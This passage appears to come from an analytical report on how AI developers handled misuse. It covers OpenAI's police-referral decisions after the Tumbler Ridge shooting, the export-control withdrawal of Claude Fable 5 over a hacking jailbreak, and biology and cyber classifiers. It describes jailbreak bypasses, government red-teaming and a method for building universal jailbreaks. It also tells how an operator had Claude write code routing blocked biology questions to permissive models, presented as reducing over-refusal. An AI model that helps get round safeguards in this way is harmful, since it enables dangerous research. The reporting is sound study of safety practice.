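OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Journal's story. Some thought the user might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian authorities, but the leaders declined.

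On the day the story came out, OpenAI explained why it had not referred the account to police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that a referral required activity indicating "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the company had judged that this account's activity did not meet that standard.

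| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and decides not to tell the police |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting; OpenAI contacts the police at some point in the next ten days |
| 20 February | The Wall Street Journal reports the ban and the internal debate |
| 24 February | Canadian ministers question OpenAI executives in Ottawa |
| 26 February | OpenAI describes looser referral criteria and makes new commitments |
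| 28 April | OpenAI publishes its referral policy |
| 29 April | Victims' families sue |
| 30 October | OpenAI reports its number of referrals for one quarter and announces new limits on ChatGPT |

During the ten days between the shooting and the Journal's story, OpenAI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) both knew about the account. The RCMP did not confirm that police had been contacted about it until after the story ran, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the flagged chats, if the news aggregator Particle.news is right in *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. The police might have made the account public eventually, but the public found out in February because people familiar with OpenAI's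 internal debate talked to the Journal.

### How the threshold changed

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the new criteria in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. The old and new thresholds both use the phrase "imminent and credible risk", but they differ in how much evidence reviewers need. According to O'Leary (2026), the criteria now allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing its target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

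OpenAI later pointed out in court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable argument that the account fell short of the old threshold, but a much weaker one under the new criteria, which don't require a target.

The effect of the new criteria is harder to judge. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. But it has published no figure for any earlier quarter, and it did not say which countries' police received the referrals or how many led to an arrest. Its first regular safety report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December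 2026, so it won't show whether referrals rose after the shooting unless OpenAI adds older figures.

Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence in November to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. He said experts on the legal team make these judgements and that the referral process has improved since Tumbler Ridge, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. He was describing his own employer, and outsiders have no figures to check his claims against.

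### Ottawa, British Columbia and the courts

Federal ministers reacted within days. Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that the ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon still wanted a detailed plan after O'Leary's letter and arranged to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September, after an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations, the federal government said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

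British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called Altman's apology for not alerting the police "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. In early September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)), and on 21 September the province sued. It alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a replacement secondary school and mental health services, and to release the chat logs (*OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*). Its privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is contesting the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy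 order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The province sued after many others had. Seven families sued first, and on 2 September thirty more people did, including teachers and students who were at the school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). By November, 41 lawsuits were before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

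On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41. It argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot. It also says it had no duty to warn anyone, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It adds that the law on defective products does not apply because ChatGPT is an online service. In any case, it wants a court in British Columbia to hear the dispute. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports the province's reply that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. Judge Corley is due to hear arguments on where the dispute should be heard on 17 December. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have warned the police.

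These lawsuits are the clearest commercial cost of the case so far. There is no sign that many customers left, and ChatGPT was the world's fifth most visited website in September. As with Grok, the people who suffered most were not necessarily users who could cancel a subscription.

The lawsuits could also give developers another reason not to look for misuse. The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who had seen the danger, and no one could make that allegation against a developer that never looked. A court could counter this by also holding developers responsible for dangers they should have looked for.

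### Whether publicity loosened the rule

Publicity clearly caused some of what OpenAI did in February. For ten days it knew about the killings and announced nothing. Six days after the story, and two days after the ministers' meeting, it made a list of promises. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for the Canadian police at the ministers' request, which they made only because the story had broken.

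Other changes make sense even without publicity. A company that learns it misjudged a killer has reason to revisit its rule, and ten days is a short time to do so. After police named the shooter, OpenAI also found that she had opened a second account after the ban, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It promised to improve that system, and would probably have wanted to do so without publicity, though perhaps less urgently.

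The looser referral criteria may predate both the shooting and the story. In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working on them with outside experts "several months ago", but she did not say when they took effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, citing the Journal, describes them as criteria OpenAI planned to adopt. The ministers' disappointment two days before her letter is also a little odd if OpenAI already had a better rule in force, though they may have wanted more.

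OpenAI has an interest in the earlier date, because it would mean the company improved its rule unprompted. But if the new criteria were in force before February, and would have led OpenAI to refer this account, checking old bans against them could have sent the case to the police before the shooting. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any such check. It might have been a large job, but OpenAI has not said how many accounts it had banned for violence.

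Dated copies of the criteria would answer much of this. Monthly referral counts would help less. A rise in late 2025 would support OpenAI's account, and one that began only after 20 February would suggest that publicity prompted the change. But at the recent pace, OpenAI would make only about 22 referrals in ten days, so a modest rise between the shooting and the story could easily be chance. Internal messages from those ten days would be better evidence, especially any written before the Journal asked for comment. If someone with authority was already proposing to change the rule by then, the killings were enough to prompt the proposal without publicity.

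The lawsuits could bring such messages out, but the dispute over sealed records is mostly about the account's history. OpenAI wants to keep the full history sealed, saying that disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages and have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The Journal's publisher has also asked the judge to open the records. The history could show whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, but not why OpenAI later changed its criteria.

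OpenAI announced further safeguards on 30 October. ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent. By then OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and eight US states had sued it that month over alleged harm to users, particularly teenagers. The timing is consistent with a response to legal pressure, but eight months is also long enough for OpenAI to have studied what went wrong and developed the safeguards.

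On this evidence, publicity got Canada its promises and probably sped up other work. It does not show that publicity loosened the referral rule.

### The objection to telling the police more often

OpenAI had serious reasons for a high threshold. It told CityNews that it avoids referring too many people because police arriving unannounced can be distressing, and because of privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and most who write about violence will never commit any. As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and ten of the users will attack someone. A rule that refers 1,000 users and catches eight of the ten would also send police to 992 people who were never going to attack anyone.

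One of OpenAI's own examples shows how a referral can affect the person reported. The company told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but it may also have led to the detention of an innocent man by investigators who had seen only his half of the conversation.

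The best argument for referring the account to the police is that a developer sees only what a user writes, while the police can investigate further. In Tumbler Ridge the police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it. A referral would have told them about the conversations as well, and they could have responded with something milder than an arrest. It might still have failed, because the police later returned the guns to their lawful owner and might have found the conversations no more alarming than OpenAI's leaders did.

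A wider rule could also backfire if people with violent thoughts stop typing them. OpenAI could help settle the argument by publishing how many of its referrals the police found groundless, but it has not promised to include that number in its safety report.

### An attacker who was easy to find

The shooter was not skilled at avoiding detection. OpenAI's automated system noticed her account, and once the police had her name, OpenAI could find her second account. A name would have been much less use against the hacktivist who worked through other people's stolen API keys. Referring a user to the police also depends on a local force that can reach them, so it doesn't help against an intelligence service working from its own country.

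The harm was also obvious. Violent attackers usually end up dead or in custody, so police can search their devices and accounts, which investigators of break-ins rarely get to do. This access may be why the Southport Inquiry could review more than 30 cases, involving eleven models, in which AI had allegedly assisted a mass-casualty attack.

ChatGPT's part in the attack is also in dispute. The province says the shooter used it to plan the killings. OpenAI says use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. In October US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, alleging that the two discussed it on Discord from November 2025. OpenAI might therefore have missed much of the planning even if it had reviewed its records perfectly.

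The 18-year-old shooter got round a ban by opening another account, and OpenAI didn't notice until the police named her. A competent criminal should find that at least as easy. If OpenAI had banned such a criminal in June 2025 and he had gone on to steal data from a hospital, the police would probably have had no name to publish, and OpenAI might never have learned that its decision mattered.

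## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak with no reported victim

Investigators can rarely tell from a break-in which model the attacker used, but people who demonstrate a jailbreak always know the model because they chose it. They can also report the jailbreak to the developer, the press or a government the same day, without waiting for someone to get hurt. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest model for almost three weeks because of such a demonstration.

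### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These matter because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

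Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon took its concerns to senior officials. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative, but Politico reported that the government had asked for its feedback, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Amazon was not a neutral tester, because it has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, provides much of its computing power and sells models that compete with Claude, as the newsletter AI Central notes in *Investor and Informant*.

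Accounts of the next day conflict. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

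On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

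### What the bypass produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

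Anthropic had an interest in that result. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, created Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's research and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass". The researchers also needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts.

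More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their experience with other models is relevant, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's research. If she was right, the other signatories could not judge the bypass itself.

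Neither Anthropic's comparison nor Moussouris's reading shows how far the bypass could have gone. A flaw that a small, older model can exploit is too easy to test whether an attacker using the same method on Fable 5 could have reached its rarer abilities. Anthropic's statement that the method exposed nothing unique to Mythos fairly describes what Amazon's researchers obtained, but Anthropic's post doesn't report any attempt to use the method on harder flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on the day of its release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

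Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was still dealing with the department at the time, so it had good reason to quote CAISI accurately. But the public knows of this assessment only through Anthropic, which benefits from it. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

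### Screenshots that may show nothing

A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and posted screenshots of what he said were its answers on hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained publicly available general information, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The company added that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Pliny's claims remain in dispute.

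When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, which may answer it instead. A screenshot can therefore link an answer to the product without showing which model wrote it.

More generally, alarming screenshots are doubtful evidence because a jailbroken model can write something that sounds criminal but is useless to a criminal. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used knowledge-heavy questions, without jailbreak methods, to test whether models knew dangerous things and could plan harmful tasks. They found a mismatch between how often jailbreaks succeeded against models and how much harmful knowledge the models had. They also found that the AI models researchers often use to judge whether a jailbreak has worked tended to react to toxic wording, so these judges can count useless output as a success.

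Fable 5 is unlikely to lack knowledge, because its underlying model is very good at hacking. But the study does undermine the assumption that an alarming answer must be helpful. A judge that relies on wording could also mistake a dangerous answer for a safe one, and so miss the kind of ordinary-looking help that Claude gave Bissa Scanner's operator. Yan and colleagues did not test this on real attacks, but quiet misuse could plausibly escape attention this way while researchers debate screenshots.

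### Scoring the bypass

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

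| Criterion | What raises the score | Evidence on Amazon's bypass | Reasonable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and several could find the same flaws | Zero |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | It worked on a number of flaws but produced only one exploit demonstration | Low |
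| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill to get from the jailbreak to a working attack | The method was simple, but turning the output into scripts took several manual steps | Middling |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find | Few people had the research at first, but others could easily have found the method | High |

According to Anthropic, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the bypass rates CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. Assessors may raise a level when the criteria understate the danger, for example because developers have no way to fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. That reason doesn't seem to apply here, because Anthropic had a classifier blocking the behaviour within weeks, despite Moussouris's opinion that nobody could meaningfully fix it. CJS-0 therefore seems right on the published evidence.

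The level could rise sharply, though, if someone showed that the method also worked on a flaw that no other widely available model could find. The capability gain would then no longer be zero, and the high score for discoverability would count.

The scale also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, which the formula for a developer's commercial loss leaves out. But if several developers release models that can do the same dangerous thing, each can cite the others to score its own jailbreaks at zero, even though attackers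 as a whole are better off than a year earlier.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but object that developers grade reports about their own models and have reason to understate the severity. They want an independent body to receive jailbreak reports and grade them by a common standard. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the matter, but also direct experience of how developers dispute severity.

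### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export under the rules he invoked, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on that ground.

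Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. If CAISI did this one, it supplied the government's risk assessment and also, by Anthropic's account, praised the safeguards. The two could be consistent, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials won't accept.

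Semafor reported a more specific fear, that a group linked to China had already used the same bypass. It was unclear what evidence officials had. According to Financial Express, Anthropic disputed the report, saying that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it and that it blocks its products inside China. The block offers little reassurance, because many attackers who used older Claude models worked through other people's accounts. If the suspicion was well founded, the government had a much stronger case than it made in public.

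David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had been warned and had chosen not to fix or remove the model, according to Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back*. Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that this hostility raised "serious questions" about the motive. The order also did not cover OpenAI's comparable tools for finding and fixing flaws, CyberScoop notes. However, the government did put an OpenAI model through reviews that the company called unsustainable, according to Axios.

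### The price of getting the model back

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's research in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic intends its classifiers to allow them. Moussouris continued her criticism after Fable 5 returned, arguing that overactive safeguards "shoot down defenders" while attackers carry on.

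Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, for people who find hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

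Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will assign technical staff to help test them and set aside computing power for government research. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports with them before publication. This gives people outside the company an early view of quiet misuse, though officials still depend on Anthropic to detect the cases.

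The commercial cost of the suspension is much harder to measure. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that it probably did little damage to businesses, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. Customers who had upgraded after its release could cancel for a partial refund. Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools among 70,000 American companies later stalled at 11%, according to 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian report on data from the payments firm Ramp. That figure cannot show what the suspension cost, because Fable 5 was expensive and OpenAI had released a cheaper rival, GPT-5.6.

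Any customers Anthropic lost may have cared little about the jailbreak. The Chinese developer Zhipu released a new open-weight model within 24 hours of the order and presented the ban as evidence that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to AI Central, though the new model may explain part of the rise. Forrester also saw the main lesson for businesses as the risk that someone could switch a model off with little warning. Customers worried about that want a developer that stays on good terms with its government, or a model nobody can withdraw.

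Before the order, customers had been pushing for weaker safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users had complained its protections were too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days had real drawbacks with customers. The pressure to tighten safeguards came from the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models, so the threat extends to Anthropic's competitors.

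### Precaution or overreaction

The episode may have drawn more attention than its severity warranted. A bypass that rates CJS-0, with no reported victim, led to a worldwide shutdown, a new classifier and a reporting programme, all within three weeks. Other reports get far less attention. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic accepts reports about jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons only through a closed programme with strict confidentiality terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats hacking differently because of external pressure, since the danger does not appear to explain the difference.

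The attention in this case did not have to come from the public, however, because Amazon had access to senior officials and its research reached the government privately. Public claims may also have played a part, since CyberScoop reports that a jailbreak claim by another researcher alarmed the administration too.

The defence of the government is that quiet misuse is hard to detect. If an intruder had used the bypass on the day after release, the victim would probably not have known by 12 June, and might never have learned that a model was involved. The lack of a reported victim after three days was therefore weak evidence of safety. A government that waits for a victim to name the model may wait indefinitely, and no customer was going to demand action on behalf of strangers. Withdrawing the model was also a precaution that disrupted fairly little, because few businesses depended on it yet.

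The case for withdrawing Fable 5 as a precaution still depends on how much it would have helped attackers beyond what other available models could do. If attackers could have done the same with another model, the withdrawal prevented little harm, and it also took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders.

Anthropic said on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could match what the bypass had produced. Officials had no reason to take its word for it that evening, and a pause of a few days to check would have been easy to defend. Keeping Fable 5 off the market until 30 June is harder to justify on the evidence now public, unless the suspicion about the Chinese group was better founded than anyone has shown. The most important question was whether the bypass worked on flaws that other models could not find. CAISI was well placed to test this, but if it did, the instruction to stop publishing its evaluations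 would have kept the result from everyone outside the government and Anthropic.

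## Biological and cyber safeguards built ahead of a public disaster, and how uneven they are

Anthropic and OpenAI put special protections on biological questions in 2025, about a year before the government forced Fable 5 offline. Nobody was known to have started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, and there had been no scandal. This suggests that developers don't fix only what embarrasses them in public.

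Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with layered defences on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Both companies acted because of their own tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution without definite evidence that its model could do so.

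Anthropic says it aimed these early protections mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because its 2025 models were far from able to help an expert with dangerous research. It can no longer say that of its newest models, so Fable 5 refuses a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and dangerous uses.

### What the protections cost

Classifiers use computing power on every request and sometimes turn away honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's system raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that runs a light check on every conversation and a thorough one only on suspicious conversations. It needed about a fortieth of the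 computing of a version that checked everything thoroughly, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

Cunningham and colleagues published those figures before the release of Fable 5, which has broader restrictions, so the newest models probably refuse requests from more biologists. The figures also leave out the wages of the people who build and test the classifiers. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before it released Fable 5, but it is hard to estimate the budget from that without knowing how many people were on the staff before.

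The protections cost little to run, so they are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they first appear. A company can refuse one extra request in 2,000 without losing many customers. The low cost also gives developers little excuse for not building them.

Company policy seems to have mattered most to the developers who did spend money on safeguards. Both had promised in writing in 2023 to add protections once a model came close to certain dangerous abilities, and the 2025 protections followed from those promises. Governments also applied pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked both companies' safeguards and helped them fix the weaknesses it found, and Anthropic trained a further classifier to end the suspension of Fable 5. The influence of employees is harder to document. Some people join these companies because they worry about catastrophic misuse, but staff concern doesn't always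 decide what a company does. OpenAI's leaders declined to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter when staff urged them to.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute measures how well the protections work by how long its own experts need to break them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. But the team had broken every model it had tried, and Davies calls the measure rough. The attackers also improve with practice, so an hour of their work in 2025 achieved more than an hour the year before.

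Davies credits the improvement to money and effort. Companies gained much more from building classifiers and training their models specifically to resist attacks than from making the models more capable. Many researchers had expected smarter models to become harder to trick without such work. In a public contest that the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation.

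Developers have focused their safeguards mostly on biology. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological questions, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies says this is why a model can look robust in its developer's documentation while people on social media post toxic things it has written.

Developers guarded against dangerous biology answers far better than against toxic text, even though toxic text produces the screenshots and a dangerous answer to a biologist normally stays private. This is awkward for the argument about market feedback, because the worked example predicts the opposite.

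One reply is that a biological attack would not stay quiet, because governments would investigate it intensively. Developers may have been guarding against the most visible kind of failure, which would still be a response to expected public consequences. Hacking is a better test because it usually does stay quiet, and Anthropic acted later there. It doubled its cyber safeguards staff more than a year after it began banning the 832 hackers' accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. But no public disaster prompted that step either, so expected publicity explains the order in which the company acted better than it explains why the company acted at all.

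Protections in other fields were still weak in the spring of 2026. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for terrorist attacks in under 12 hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb, which a bomb squad commander confirmed would detonate. The other two produced plans to attack the electrical grid, with some mistakes.

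The investigators knew which chatbot produced which plan but did not say, so customers had no way to avoid the worst of the four. By September Anthropic had launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It mentions them alongside lessons from its own investigations of people who used Claude to develop weapons.

### Five research projects that reached Claude

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim any of the scientists meant harm, so these are cases of possible misuse. It withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check the cases. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

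| Research | What the safeguards did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the requests | The service the scientists used sent blocked questions to a rival's model |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for weeks |
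| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system | Did not block it | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to improve on them | Mostly did not interfere | Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not interfere | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 |

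The classifier worked as intended in the chikungunya case, but the scientists had other options. They reached Claude through a service for dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. The service disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention arrangement to hide the content. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the service, but the operator was back within days.

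The operator then changed the software so that sensitive biology questions went to more permissive models. Before each new version went live, an automatic test failed if any of those questions still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the operator had presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

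In the bird flu case, the classifiers did limit the help the researcher got. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the two weaker models about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic estimates that this was mainly clerical help and that a stronger model would have contributed much more. The company is judging the damage done by its own product, but its estimate is consistent with its account of the two models, which it says cannot perform expert biological research.

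The other three projects got through because the classifiers were not built to stop them. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to find genes that switch off an immune defence and to show that removing one weakened the virus. Someone who wanted a more dangerous virus could use the same knowledge to keep or strengthen that ability. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The toxin researcher described mostly medical aims and asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

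As in computer security, honest and dangerous users ask the same questions, so a classifier strict enough to stop all three projects would also have stopped much research on pain. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for using Claude from places where it isn't sold, so the biological safeguard did little to end those projects.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' best biological abilities only to users it has vetted. It also wants to see which institution an account belongs to and to keep enough data to spot misuse, but business customers have already resisted the 30-day retention rule. Vetting also takes up the time of honest scientists, who greatly outnumber people seeking to misuse the models. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, and most were ordinary civilian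 science.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

The chikungunya case shows why one developer's safeguards depend on another's. A refusal from Claude protects much less if another model answers the question. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measured how much safeguards differ among the leading models.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 known components of jailbreaks, mostly from published research and public forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester on their team put together another 500 by judgement. They tested the candidates on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were technical questions with little legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed, and the other half were openly harmful.

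To save money, they first tested each candidate on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it succeeded on fewer than half. They tested the remaining candidates on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
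|---|---|---|---|---|
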